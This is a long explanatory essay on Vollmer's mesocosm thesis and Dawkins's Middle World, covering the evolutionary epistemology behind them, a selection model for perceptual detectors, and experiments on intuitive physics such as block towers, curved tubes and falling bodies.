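# The mesocosm thesis: how far evolved human intuition reaches, and whether it covers superhuman AI

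## What do Vollmer's mesocosm and Dawkins's Middle World claim?

The mesocosm thesis holds that natural selection fitted human perception and intuition to things of medium size, speed and duration, such as a stone, a running animal or a winter, because human ancestors had to deal with such things to survive. Atoms, galaxies and speeds near that of light played no comparable part in that selection, so people's intuitions about them may be misleading or missing. Gerhard Vollmer, a German physicist and philosopher, gave the thesis its philosophical form in 1975 and called the region in which unaided human faculties work the mesocosm. Thirty years later, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins brought much the same idea to a large public under the name Middle World.

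An intuition, in this discussion, is a judgement that seems true at once, without conscious reasoning. It can seem obvious that a table will hold a cup, and equally obvious that the heavier of two stones will land well before the lighter, but only the first judgement is right. So it would be useful to know the range of a faculty, meaning the conditions under which selection or training shaped it and for which its reliability has some explanation. The first examples came from physics. The same question now comes up about minds, and about superhuman AI in particular, because no human ancestor ever met an AI system that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work.

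### Two programmes under one name

Vollmer's thesis belongs to evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge that treats cognitive faculties as products of evolution. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term in 1974, though the idea has roots in Darwin, Herbert Spencer and William James. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes two programmes that share the name. One extends evolutionary biology to the parts of animals used in cognition, such as the brain and the senses. The other uses selection as a model for how knowledge grows. Scientists propose theories, criticism and experiment eliminate most of them, and new work starts from the survivors. Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation is a well-known example of this second programme.

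Neither programme supports the other. Even a correct account of how selection shaped the brain gives no reason to think that theories evolve by selection, and a history of science that describes selection among theories does not show that brains are adaptations for knowing. The mesocosm thesis depends only on the evolution of cognitive faculties, so a reader who thinks Popper was wrong about science can still accept it.

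It also has that programme's problems. Biologists are often unsure whether a given organ or capacity is an adaptation, and if so to what, and the fossil record of brains and sense organs is sparse. The thesis also combines a historical claim, that selection fitted perception to a certain range, with advice not to rely on perception outside that range. Critics such as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim deny that causal histories of this sort can settle what anyone ought to believe. Someone could accept the history and still want an argument for the advice.

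### Vollmer's mesocosm

Vollmer took a doctorate in theoretical physics in 1971 and a second in philosophy in 1974, and published *Evolutionäre Erkenntnistheorie* ("Evolutionary Epistemology") in 1975. Academia Europaea's *Gerhard Vollmer* lists an eighth edition of the book in 2002 and translations into Chinese, Japanese and Russian. It lists no English translation, which may be part of why English-speaking readers mostly know the idea from Dawkins.

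In the book, Vollmer mainly asks why the structures of human cognition, such as the way people see colour, space and shape, suit the world. He answers that they do because they evolved in it. He builds on the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had reinterpreted Kant's forms of thought as inherited products of evolution.

If human faculties fit the world because our ancestors had to cope with it, the fit should reach about as far as the things they had to cope with, and nobody has grounds to expect it to reach much further. Vollmer calls the part of the world within this limit the mesocosm, or the world of middle dimensions. Humans can perceive, picture and act on it without instruments or theory. He also calls it the cognitive niche of humans. Just as an ecological niche is the part of an environment that a species is equipped to live off, a cognitive niche is the part it can handle with its inherited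 faculties.

The definition has to cover more than seeing, because a thing can be in plain view and still lie outside the mesocosm. Anyone can see the Sun, for example, but nobody can act on it, and hardly anybody can picture how far away it is. The ancient belief that the Sun is a smallish object moving over a large, still Earth is roughly what one would expect from people who could only see it.

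Vollmer discusses the mesocosm in a part of his book on science and objectivity, just before a section on removing the human features from our picture of the world. Jordan (2017), in *Physik und Biologie der Erkenntnis*, a Vienna master's thesis on two other natural philosophers, quotes from the opening of that section. Vollmer writes there that we want to know how the world is constituted, so we go beyond what is given to us and form hypotheses and theories, with which we hope to hit on certain features of the world in itself. He says science in this way makes our world picture objective, and adds in brackets that it does so by intention.

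The bracket is a real hedge, since Vollmer calls his position hypothetical realism: there is a real world with a structure of its own, people can know some of that structure, and all such knowledge stays open to revision. The title of his English chapter on the subject, *Mesocosm and Objective Knowledge* (1984), is a fair guide to what he wants from the concept. Human knowing starts in the mesocosm, and people gain objective knowledge, when they do, by working their way out of it.

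### Dawkins's Middle World

In his TEDGlobal talk *Why the universe seems so strange*, Dawkins (2005) begins with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's suspicion that the universe is "not only queerer [stranger] than we suppose, but queerer than we can suppose". Dawkins asks what limits our ability to suppose, and he looks for the answer in the history of the brain. Brains evolved to help bodies survive at the sizes and speeds at which bodies operate, and he calls this medium-scaled environment Middle World. He returned to the idea in the last chapter of *The God Delusion* (2006).

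Dawkins's first example is a rock. Even the densest rock is almost entirely empty space: if the nucleus of one atom were a fly in the middle of a sports stadium, the next nucleus would be a fly in the next stadium. Rocks feel solid because hands cannot pass through them, and representing them as impenetrable helps the brain steer the body around them. Dawkins suggests that if human ancestors had needed to find their way among atoms, people would probably perceive the empty space between them.

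The stadium comparison can mislead, because flies and stadiums are themselves Middle World objects, and quantum theory does not describe electrons as specks with nothing in between. A listener who takes it literally has swapped one familiar picture for another. Dawkins repeats a story from a magazine article about where this can lead. In 1983 Albert Stubblebine, an American general in charge of military intelligence, reasoned that he and his office wall were both mostly space, so he could walk through the wall by merging the spaces. He tried it and banged his nose. The anecdote is weak evidence, but in it ordinary intuition about the wall was right, and the general's mistake was to apply a half-understood fact about atoms at the scale of walls.

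Intuition fails with falling bodies, since people find it hard to believe Galileo's claim that a heavy and a light object would hit the ground together if there were no air friction. Dawkins attributes this to the air friction that is always present in Middle World, and says that creatures that had evolved in a vacuum would expect the two to land at the same moment. The example involves nothing very small, very large or very fast. Only the absence of air is outside ordinary human conditions, so the range of intuition must include circumstances as well as magnitudes.

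There are two doubts about this case. First, every child grows up surrounded by air, so learning within one lifetime could produce the same expectation without selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these as ontogeny, the development of an individual, and phylogeny, the development of a lineage, and Dawkins's phrase for intuition, "schooled in Middle World", could describe either. Second, two stones of unequal weight dropped from a roof land almost together, in air and at everyday speeds. Someone who expects the heavier stone to land well before the lighter one is wrong about an event well inside Middle World, even allowing for friction.

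Dawkins uses other species to show that "middle" is relative to a body and a way of life. Gravity dominates human life and people barely notice surface tension, while the reverse is true for a small insect. The thermal motion of molecules constantly batters bacteria, but humans are too big to feel it. He argues that an animal perceives a model of the world, and that the kind of model depends on how the animal uses it. A water strider lives on the surface of a pond, so it doesn't need a three-dimensional model. A bat and a swallow both chase insects through the air, so their models must be much alike, although the bat builds its model from echoes and the swallow from light. This is close to Vollmer's cognitive niche, though Dawkins does not use the term.

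He then compares Middle World to the visible band of the electromagnetic spectrum, the narrow range of frequencies that people see as colours. Outside that band we are blind without instruments. The comparison illustrates a limited range well, but it covers only failures in which we perceive nothing, as when radio waves reach the eye. Our mistake about Galileo's falling bodies is closer to confidently seeing the wrong colour.

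### The scale of improbability

Dawkins adds probability to size and speed, which changes the thesis more than it may seem to. His example is a marble statue that waves its hand. The atoms in the marble are always vibrating in different directions, so the hand stays still. If they all happened to move the same way at once, and then back again, the hand would wave. The odds against this are so great that someone who had been writing out their zeros since the origin of the universe would not have finished. Dawkins argues that people mostly use "impossible" for events too rare to turn up in a human life.

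A person who noticed one event every second for eighty years would notice about two and a half billion. They would very probably never see something that had a one in a trillion chance of happening each second, and they would lose nothing by treating it as impossible. But the chance that an event with probability p occurs at least once in N independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which grows with N, and N can be far larger than the number of events a person could notice in a lifetime.

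Dawkins's own example is the origin of life. He takes 10^20, a hundred billion billion, as a good estimate of the number of planets in the universe. He then describes a scale on which life might start once per planet, once per star, once per galaxy, or once in the whole universe, with frogs turning into princes far beyond the end of it. If the chance of life starting on any one planet is one in 10^20, the chance that it starts at least once across 10^20 planets is about 63 per cent. With ten times as many planets, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent, so an event that any observer on a single planet would dismiss is close to certain to happen somewhere.

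Dawkins also takes the observer's position into account. If life arose only once, it must have arisen on Earth, because we exist here. A theory of life's origin may therefore postulate chemistry as unlikely as one in 10^20 per planet without being ruled out. Dawkins does not think anyone will need to assume odds that low, because he suspects that life is fairly common.

Intuition fails differently in such cases than it does with atoms. We can easily picture chemicals in a warm pool, but we have no feel for the number of pools, because our sense of what is possible was formed on the scale of human lifetimes.

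### A theory of knowledge and an explanation of strangeness

Vollmer and Dawkins agree about how human intuition evolved but use that history for different ends. Vollmer is defending a theory of knowledge, so he must explain why human cognition fits some parts of the world and not others, and how physics can still give us knowledge of the parts it doesn't fit. Dawkins has the easier task of explaining why well-tested results seem bizarre even to people who accept them, and his talk does this mostly with thought experiments. He suggests, for example, that we would find Einstein easier if our ancestors had travelled near the speed of light. Nobody can run that experiment, so it illustrates the thesis without testing it.

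Vollmer and Dawkins differ most clearly over the word "really". Dawkins says a neutrino with a brain would hold that rocks really do consist of empty space, and that for any animal "really" is whatever its brain needs it to be to survive. Taken strictly, this would make the physicist's account of a rock no truer than the climber's, and would contradict Dawkins's remark that science has taught us something about rocks. He presumably does not mean it strictly, since he also speaks of a real world that the brain's models are built to deal with. Vollmer's realism addresses the problem directly by treating solidity as how rocks appear to creatures of human size, and atomic theory as an attempt, which may fail, to describe rocks as they are independently of such creatures.

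### Three claims of different strength

People who invoke the mesocosm may be claiming that we cannot picture what lies outside it, that our intuitions about the outside are unreliable, or that we cannot know the outside at all. Readers can easily mistake an argument for one of these claims as support for another.

Vollmer and Dawkins both hold that we cannot picture what lies outside the mesocosm or Middle World. Vollmer makes this part of his definition, and Dawkins says that being creatures of Middle World limits what we can imagine. Dawkins is less sure that the limit is fixed, and later in the talk he wonders whether computer games could give children a feel for quantum theory. One of his examples also suggests that the limit is not sharp, and that a mind can go a step or so past its experience when the next step continues a familiar series. Haldane guessed that a dog could rank two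 fatty acids by molecular weight from their smell, as a person can rank piano wires by their notes. Dawkins adds that a dog that had never met a third, heavier acid of the same family might imagine its smell about as easily as we imagine a trumpet playing one note higher than we have ever heard.

Whether intuition is reliable is a separate question from whether people can picture something. People can easily picture a heavy ball and a light ball landing together, yet they still judge that this won't happen. Most people have neither a picture of an electron's spin nor an opinion about it. Dawkins's Galileo example commits him to the view that intuition is unreliable outside Middle World. Vollmer's commitment follows from his view that inherited faculties fit the mesocosm and that science has to correct the picture they supply. Neither needs to say that intuition is always wrong outside the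 mesocosm, since it may be right by luck or because some distant region happens to resemble the mesocosm. But the explanation for why intuition is right within the mesocosm doesn't apply outside it. Dawkins also speaks of "a social version of Middle World", made up of the people around us, and for judgements about minds this claim about reliability matters more than any limit on picturing.

Haldane suspected that there are more things in heaven and earth than any philosophy can dream of, which is at least close to saying that the world outside the mesocosm is unknowable. Vollmer rejects that as a general claim. In the passage Jordan quotes, he describes going beyond the given as the whole business of science. Dawkins leaves the question open and distinguishes two possibilities. Some things might be beyond human minds but within reach of a superior intelligence, and others might be beyond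 any mind. He asks which of the two Haldane's phrase should be taken to mean.

Dawkins gives the best evidence on this point in his opening minutes. Richard Feynman, who helped develop modern quantum theory, compared the accuracy of its predictions to giving the width of North America to within a hair's breadth. If the continent is about 5,000 kilometres wide and a hair is a tenth of a millimetre, that is one part in fifty billion. Feynman also said that anyone who thinks they understand quantum theory does not understand it. So physicists have detailed, tested knowledge of a region that even Feynman could not make intuitive sense of. One such theory is enough to refute the claim that nothing outside the mesocosm is knowable, though it doesn't show whether everything outside it is knowable.

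## Why would natural selection fit a mind to one range of scales?

Vollmer took the biological part of his thesis from Konrad Lorenz, and Lorenz took his question from Immanuel Kant. Kant held that the mind supplies the basic forms of space, time and causality rather than learning them from experience, and that nobody could have an experience without them. He called these forms a priori, meaning prior to experience. He also concluded that we can learn nothing from them about things as they are in themselves, because our minds impose these forms on whatever we perceive.

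Lorenz, in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), agreed that the forms come before anything an individual learns. He argued that they belong to the nervous system, which evolved like any other organ. A horse's hoof suits the ground of the steppe before the foal takes a step, and a fish's fin suits water before the fish hatches. The hoof suits the ground because the ground affected which horses survived over many generations, not because hooves determine what the ground is like.

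So the species acquired through natural selection what the individual has prior to experience. Animals varied in how their nervous systems handled space, and those that handled it badly left fewer offspring. Lorenz did not think that ancestors learned about space and passed the lesson on.

This gave Lorenz an answer to Kant's pessimism, because a fit that arose through dealing with the world must reflect something about the world. But the fit only had to be good enough for survival. He called the forms "inherited working hypotheses" and compared them to the printed dots of a newspaper photograph, which make a satisfactory picture until someone looks through a magnifying glass. He thought physicists had already looked closely enough to see the dots. At the atomic scale, he wrote, the intuitive form of space breaks down, and so do causality, substance and, in a certain sense, even quantity.

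Lorenz looked for such limits in animals, since people can see past an animal's limits more easily than past their own. A water shrew explores new surroundings slowly, by smell and touch, until it has memorised a sequence of movements that it can run at speed. If someone removes an obstacle that it is used to jumping, the shrew loses its way, runs back to an earlier point and tries again. Even where two loops of its path almost touch, it cuts across only by accident, whereas a rat soon finds such short cuts. The shrew has the order of places right but lacks other facts about the same space. Lorenz suspected that humans overlook equally simple solutions to their own problems. That may be so, but the shrew shows only that an animal can have a limit it doesn't notice. It doesn't show where the human limit lies, and the shrew's own limit has little to do with scale, since it fails on paths of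 ordinary size for a shrew.

Lorenz later expanded the argument into a book, translated into English as *Behind the Mirror* (1977). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes the relation he saw between the mind and the world as a partial isomorphism, in which only some of the world's structure has a counterpart in the mind.

### The monkey and the branch

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson put the argument more memorably in 1963. Barr (1964), in *The Epistemology of Causality from the Point of View of Evolutionary Biology*, quotes his remark that a monkey without a realistic perception of the branch it jumped for "was soon a dead monkey", and so did not become one of our ancestors. Simpson inferred that our perceptions give a true though incomplete picture of the outer world. His inference from survival to truth is disputable, but the incompleteness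 is what matters for the mesocosm. A jumping monkey needs to judge the branch's distance, and probably its thickness, but seeing the cells in the bark would not help it land.

Donald Campbell, who initiated and edited the English translation of Lorenz's essay, described perception as vicarious selection, because it lets an animal reject a fatal move without making it. An animal that can see a cliff can avoid stepping off it, while one that can only feel its way discovers the cliff by falling. Natural selection produced this shortcut, so the shortcut depends on the conditions under which it evolved. Campbell added that later mechanisms of this kind need not be more accurate than earlier ones, only more efficient.

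In his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), Campbell gave two reasons for trusting what we see of middle-sized objects. The first is that eyes are adaptive "in the normal ecology within which they evolved", because eyes that produced dangerously misleading beliefs would have disappeared. The second is that the object itself is plausibly helping to cause the current belief. A radar echo, for instance, supports the belief that an aeroplane is overhead, although a dense flock of birds might return a similar echo. The first reason is not enough on its own, because someone with excellent eyes can still form a false belief from a convincing film.

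### When a detector pays

These arguments explain why perception should be good at some things. A model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain why selection would stop there. In the model, an organism's environment is in one of two states, S1 or S2, and the organism can make one of two responses, R1 or R2. For Simpson's monkey, S1 could be a sound branch and S2 a rotten one, while R1 is jumping and R2 is staying put.

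W stands for the effect on fitness, roughly the expected number of offspring. Its first subscript gives the response and its second gives the state:

| | S1: sound branch | S2: rotten branch |
|---|---|---|
| R1: jump | W11 | W12 |
| R2: stay | W21 | W22 |

The monkey does better to jump when the branch is sound and to stay when it is rotten, so W11 is larger than W21, and W22 is larger than W12. Pr(S1) is the proportion of branches that are sound, and 1 − Pr(S1) is the proportion that are rotten. Pr(R1|S1) is the probability that the monkey jumps when the branch is sound, and Pr(R2|S2) is the probability that it stays when the branch is rotten. The monkey acts automatically on what its senses detect, so these last two probabilities measure how accurately it detects whether a branch is sound.

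A monkey with the detector does better than one that always jumps when

Pr(R2|S2) / (1 − Pr(R1|S1)) > Pr(S1)(W11 − W21) / [(1 − Pr(S1))(W22 − W12)]

The left side divides the detector's rate of correct warnings by its rate of false alarms. On the right, the top line is what the monkey stands to lose by refusing sound branches, and the bottom line is what it stands to gain by refusing rotten ones, each weighted by how common such branches are. The encyclopedia presents the inequality as a test against both fixed habits, but it covers only the habit of always doing R1. The detector beats always doing R2 when

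Pr(R1|S1) / (1 − Pr(R2|S2)) > (1 − Pr(S1))(W22 − W12) / [Pr(S1)(W11 − W21)]

Suppose the detector is right nine times out of ten in both states and that a mistake costs the same in either. The left side of the first inequality is then 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the results depend on how often the monkey meets a rotten branch:

| Share of rotten branches | Right side | Average fitness with the detector | Average fitness if always jumping |
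|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

At 20 per cent the detector helps, and it also easily beats always staying put, since 9 is far more than 0.25. At 0.1 per cent it does harm, because the monkey almost never meets the danger but keeps refusing good branches on false alarms.

Small differences of this kind add up over generations. In the simplest model, a type's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. If 20 per cent of branches are rotten, a detector that starts in 1 per cent of monkeys would spread to half the population in about 39 generations. If only 0.1 per cent are rotten, the share of monkeys with the detector would fall from 99 per cent to half in about 44 generations.

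Rarity does not settle the matter alone, because falling may cost far more than missing a jump. If the difference between staying and jumping on a rotten branch is more than 111 times the corresponding difference on a sound one, the detector pays even at 0.1 per cent. So selection can prepare an animal for rare events if they are deadly enough. (Some psychologists explain in this way why people are quick to suspect that a noise in the dark is somebody.)

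But if S2 never occurs, W12 and W22 drop out of the average. A monkey that would do exactly the right thing in S2 has as many offspring as one that would do something absurd, so selection can't favor either. Even a flawless detector would give no advantage, and selection would disfavor it if it had any drawback for the animal. The core of the case for a limited range is that selection gives no reason to expect a correct response to situations an animal's ancestors never met. This doesn't show that the response will be wrong.

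"Never met" needs qualifying, because ancestors met atoms all the time, in every branch. But telling one arrangement of atoms from another within the same sturdy branch would not have helped an animal make a better choice. In the model, S2 may be common here, but W22 equals W12, so selection again has nothing to act on. The limit therefore depends on what an animal could do about a thing as well as on whether the thing was there.

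The model also leaves out the resources that detection always uses. One example in the encyclopedia is a "sea moss" that grows spines when it detects a chemical from predatory sea slugs. Growing spines takes resources and the chemical comes in many concentrations, so it matters how much of the chemical triggers growth. Such demands on resources narrow the range further.

### By-products and history

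All this assumes that selection shaped human perception and thought for the things they do well. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised their colleagues for assuming too readily that traits are adaptations, a habit they called the adaptationist programme. A trait may exist only because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of carrying oxygen, and the colour itself may never have helped anyone. Traits also depend on ancestry. In Campbell's example, hydrodynamics helped shape both the shark and the killer whale, but each also keeps traits from its own ancestors. In his later work, Campbell warned against seeing perfect adaptation everywhere.

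The problem is worse for minds than for bodies. Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014), in *From computers to cultivation*, examine how evolutionary psychologists identify mental adaptations. Researchers pick a problem that ancestors probably faced, work out what features a mental mechanism would need to solve it, and test people for those features. Defenders of the method accept that some traits are by-products, but point out that biologists also infer function from form. The psychologist Robert Kurzban cites a jumping insect whose legs have interlocking gears. Biologists concluded from images alone that the gears synchronise its leaps, and Kurzban asks why psychologists should need more evidence than that.

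Barrett and colleagues reply that gears are physical structures, whereas psychologists infer a mental mechanism from behaviour. They cite a simulation of a small motor circuit in the lobster, in which over 400,000 different configurations produced virtually the same rhythm. Reliable behaviour may therefore have no single stable mechanism behind it that selection could have shaped. A lobster circuit is weak evidence about human intuition, and they admit they are assuming the finding holds for brains in general. Still, it is a fair reason not to infer that people have an adaptation for something just because they do it reliably.

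If an intuition is a by-product, the mesocosm thesis no longer explains why the intuition works where it does. The result about states that never occurred still holds, since it did not depend on any trait being an adaptation. But a by-product can also be useful for tasks very different from the problems that shaped its parts. Writing is only a few thousand years old, yet people learn to read it quickly and accurately with eyes and brains that evolved for other things. So a task being new is a reason to check how well people do it, but not enough to conclude that they will do badly.

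### One range or many?

Evolutionary psychologists of the Santa Barbara school, led by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among others, would expect intuition to have many different limits, rather than the single boundary that Vollmer's mesocosm seems to have. They hold that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, often called modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem that ancestors met repeatedly. They call the selection pressures behind a mechanism its environment of evolutionary adaptedness. Strictly, this is not a place or a period, although in practice researchers often take it to be the African habitats of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. If the Santa Barbara school is right, a mechanism for judging a throw and one for detecting cheats would have different limits, and only the limits on judging throws would have much to do with distance and time.

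The main alternative is that people acquire many of their intuitions through general learning. Supporters of modules answer that experience provides too little information for this, and that a general learner would face too many possibilities to sort through. Barrett and colleagues find that these arguments often rest on doubtful premises and don't rule out the alternatives. The question is unsettled, and it affects what the thesis can claim. If children learn what to expect of falling objects, then selection gave them only the ability to learn, and the range of scales their intuitions fit depends on their surroundings and might be different elsewhere.

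But learned expectations can be as hard to change as inherited ones. Lorenz raised a greylag goose that had run towards a window in fright as a gosling before climbing the stairs to his room. It kept making the detour long after it had stopped being afraid. One evening, when he had left it outside too long, it rushed in and took the direct route for the first time. On the third step it stopped, gave a warning cry, walked back down, made its detour to the window and climbed the stairs calmly.

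Learning also depends on inherited assumptions. An animal that learns to expect food when its keeper appears is treating a repeated sequence as a sign of a real connection. Lorenz argued that this works because repeated sequences in nature usually are causally linked. When the sequence is a coincidence, the same capacity produces superstition. General learning would make the edge of the mesocosm easier to move, but learners would still have reason to trust what they learned only where the world resembles the one they learned in and their way of learning suits it.

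### Changing climates and built surroundings

Human ancestors lived in changing environments, and some researchers think this made them good at dealing with novelty. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that our lineage repeatedly faced demanding environmental change, and that new conditions were an important driver of human cognitive evolution. Change can recur even when each change is new in its details, so a lineage that keeps meeting unfamiliar plants and prey might well evolve a general ability to work out what to do with them. This is a reply to critics who object that an adaptation to novelty is a contradiction, since selection can only respond to what recurs.

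The detector model supports a modest version of this idea. If wet and dry conditions are equally common and mistakes are equally harmful in both, the right side of the inequality is 1, and selection will favour any detector that does better than chance, provided the detector itself doesn't reduce fitness. Variable surroundings therefore favour flexible animals. But the wet and dry years, the plants and the prey were all of middling size and speed, so a variable climate could have widened the human range considerably without favouring correct intuitions about electrons. It may have favoured reasoning that can reach further, but such reasoning is slower than the immediate judgements the thesis is about.

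Lewontin's more basic complaint was that the picture of a hoof fitting a steppe treats the environment as fixed in advance, so that organisms must adapt to it or die. He considered this bad biology. Organisms partly choose what counts as their environment, and they also build it. Beavers make dams, and the first photosynthetic organisms added oxygen to the air. Humans have gone much further, and a child today grows up among clocks and cars, which did not exist in the Pleistocene.

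People change the conditions in which they learn, and over many generations they can also change which inherited traits do well. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use facts about the Pleistocene to draw a permanent edge around the mesocosm. The range may still have an edge, though. People mostly build things for human bodies to use, so much of what they have added to their surroundings, from door handles to car seats, is itself middle-sized.

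### What counts as a mismatch

An evolutionary mismatch can be defined as a difference in the environment that stops an inherited trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it, or makes the trait less effective at producing it. Pale peppered moths, for example, were hard to see against lichen-covered bark. When soot killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark, the moths still had pale wings, so birds could see them.

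By this definition, something is not a mismatch just because it is new, and a mismatch can be harmless. For example, on an island without cats, a mouse's ability to escape from cats has no effect, but the mouse is better off.

The sea moss's defense can fail through an error of detection or an error of response. If a researcher adds the slug's chemical to a tank with no slugs in it, the sea moss will grow spines it doesn't need, because it has detected a danger that isn't there. If a new kind of slug gives off the same chemical but can eat through spines, the sea moss will detect a real danger, but its spines won't protect it. Human intuition could likewise lead someone to misjudge a situation, or to judge it correctly and take the wrong action.

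Neither error occurs with a single atom, since humans have no inherited faculty for detecting atoms that could mislead them. Experiments should reveal whether a faculty is missing or misfiring. People who lack a relevant faculty should mostly have no opinion or make scattered guesses, whereas if a faculty responds to something outside its range, many people should confidently make the same mistake. A shared mistake would still not prove that selection was responsible, because people who grow up in similar surroundings can also learn the same wrong lesson.

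## Do experiments show that intuition works only in the middle range?

The mesocosm thesis makes the testable predictions that people should judge well inside the mesocosm and should judge badly, or have no opinion, far outside it. The psychologists who ran the relevant experiments were mostly asking other questions, such as how people predict where a ball will go, so their results test the thesis only indirectly.

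### Infants and block towers

Some of the best evidence that intuition works in the middle range comes from babies. Elizabeth Spelke, Renée Baillargeon and other psychologists show infants an event that breaks a physical rule and measure whether they look at it longer than at an ordinary one. Spelke and colleagues define two such rules in *Early knowledge of object motion*. Continuity means an object's path has no gaps, so a ball can't get from one side of a room to the other without passing through the space between. Solidity means two objects never occupy the same place at the same time, so a ball can't fall through a shelf.

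*Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes research suggesting that infants expect objects to persist, hold together and move along smooth paths. By around six months, they also expect solids and liquids to behave differently. Their understanding of support, containment and collisions changes several times in the first year.

An expectation that appears so early may well be inherited. But a six-month-old has already spent much of its waking life looking at objects, and infants' expectations about whether one object will support another change gradually, which looks more like learning.

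The usual test of adults' physical intuition uses a tower of blocks. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people judge whether a stack will fall by running something like a physics simulation in their heads. According to *Life and Understanding*, their computer model of this, the "intuitive physics engine", applies a few elementary rules of mechanics to the stack many times, with small random variations, and treats the runs as a statistical sample. If the stack falls in 80 runs out of 100, the model puts the chance of a fall at 80 per cent. The variations can represent a viewer's uncertainty about exactly where each block is.

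People's predictions fit noisy simulations of this kind well, but they can still be wrong, because a noisy model also makes mistakes. *When it all falls down* points out that some apparent errors are reasonable judgements under uncertainty. To avoid such cases, the study used only towers on which pilot participants had mostly agreed with an exact simulation. That is sensible for comparing people's skill, but it means a high score can't show how well people judge towers in general, because the study left out the towers that fool people.

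*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* used a later version of the task. Participants viewed 48 unstable towers of 11 to 21 blocks, each from a camera that circled it, and predicted which side of a platform most of the blocks would land on. They saw the result for only one practice tower, so they could not improve by checking their answers.

According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, psychologists were still debating in January 2025 whether people really simulate, and some recent experiments favoured a simpler account, in which people rely on a good-enough but rather inflexible link between what they see and how they respond. If people do simulate, their intuition could in principle extend to an unfamiliar tower, because they could apply the same rules to new values, whereas an inflexible link would probably fail once things looked different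 enough. Even simulation may not reach far. *Enhancing Robotic Perception through Synchronized Simulation and Physical Common-Sense Reasoning* mentions an objection from some critics, who think the theory applies only over short times and small distances.

### Balls that leave curved tubes

Unlike the tower experiments, a 1980 study by McCloskey, Caramazza and Green is not encouraging for the thesis. They asked university students to draw the path a moving object would take in several situations. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, had striking misconceptions. Many drew curved paths for objects that no outside force was acting on.

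In the best-known problem of this kind, a ball rolls through a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight when it comes out, because the wall of the tube no longer pushes it sideways, but many students predict that it will keep curving. McCloskey and his co-workers likened this to a medieval theory that an internal "impetus" keeps a moving object on its path, whether straight or curved.

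A ball in a tube is medium-sized and slow, and its motion lasts only seconds, so people should predict its path correctly if selection fitted intuition to such things. But students who draw the path wrongly may be relying on a half-remembered theory instead of intuition. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) asked people to pick out the natural path from false ones, shown either in still pictures or in a display of the ball in motion. Adults did better when they could see the motion, which suggests that perception is more accurate here than opinion.

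Seeing the motion does not always help. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) ran five experiments on throwing, which people practise from childhood. Up to half of the participants wrongly believed that a ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the hand. The hand stops pushing at release, and air resistance then slows the ball's forward motion. Participants made the same mistake when they watched animations of throws at shallow angles as they had on paper. They also accepted some very odd trajectories as natural.

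Yet people who get this wrong can still throw and catch well. Selection acts on whether a throw hits its target, not on what the thrower would say about the ball's speed. A defender of the thesis can therefore say that selection fitted our hand-eye coordination to the middle range but not our opinions. This is plausible, but it gives up much of the thesis, because Vollmer and Dawkins wanted to explain how people judge what the world is like.

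### The same tube with water in it

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, tested whether people still make the curved-path mistake in a more familiar setting. They showed 80 students a clear plastic tube coiled through one and a half turns. Each student drew the path a ball bearing would take on leaving the tube, and the path water would take if someone attached a hose and sent water through. Only 31 students drew a straight path for the ball, but 53 drew one for the water, perhaps because most people have seen water shoot straight out of a curved garden hose.

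Answering the water problem correctly first did not clearly help students with the ball problem. Among students who got the water problem right, 15 of the 26 who did it first also got the ball problem right, compared with 10 of the 27 who did the ball problem first. With so few students, a gap of that size could easily be chance, though some benefit is still possible.

In a second experiment, with 81 women, the researchers added a rifle with a curved barrel. Nobody in a pilot study had used such a gun, but many insisted they had seen one in cartoons or films. Of the 81 participants, 51 got both the water and the bullet right and 39 got the ball right. Those who did the familiar problems first did no better on the ball than the rest. One participant, who had earned As in two years of school physics, explained that bullets always go straight and that water does too, however twisted the hose.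 She still expected the ball to follow the curve of the tube.

Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people first search their memory for a similar event and, only if they find none, rely on general ideas about motion, which are often wrong. Familiar events can also mislead people, since some participants predicted a curved path for the water and cited whirlpools.

People did better with water than with a ball in the same tube, so the tube's size can't explain the difference. To account for Dawkins's example of falling bodies, we already have to define an intuition's range by circumstances as well as magnitudes. But if that range includes only the kinds of events a person has seen, in a garden or even in a cartoon, then experience explains more of the accuracy than natural selection does.

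### Did Aristotle get the middle range right?

Psychologists may be judging people's intuitions against the wrong physics. Newton's first law describes motion when no force acts, but everything on the Earth's surface moves through air or water, which resist it. Rovelli (2013) argues in *Aristotle's Physics* that Aristotle's theory correctly approximates Newton's for objects in a fluid, just as Newton's theory correctly approximates Einstein's for slow objects in weak gravity.

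Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster, and that the same object falls faster through a thinner medium. Rovelli recovers both claims from Newton's laws. Gravity pulls a falling body down with a force mg, its mass times the acceleration of gravity. The fluid resists with a force Cρv², where ρ is the fluid's density, v is the body's speed and C depends on the body's size and shape. (Buoyancy is small enough to ignore for a stone in air.) The body speeds up until the two forces balance, and from then on it falls at the constant speed

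v = √(mg / Cρ)

A falling body's steady speed is greater if the body is heavier and smaller if the fluid is denser, as Aristotle said. But he didn't know that the speed increases with the square root of the weight. If one ball weighs four times as much as another of the same size and shape, it eventually falls twice as fast, not four times as fast. Anyone can observe this by dropping pieces of metal in water, where they reach their steady speed almost at once.

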